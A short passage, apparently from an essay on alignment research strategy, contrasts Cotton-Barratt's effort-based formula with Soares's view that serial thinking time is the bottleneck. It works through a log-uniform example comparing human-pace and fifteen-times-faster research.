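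Cotton-Barratt's formula also treats all effort as interchangeable, which Soares denies. If the obstacle is serial time, the threshold is a number of years of thinking, and adding researchers doesn't reduce it. Suppose the threshold is between 1 and 100 years, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A two-year project at human pace then has a 15% chance of success, whether it employs ten researchers or ten thousand. At fifteen times human pace, if experiments keep up, the same two years contain 30 years of thinking, and the chance is 74%.
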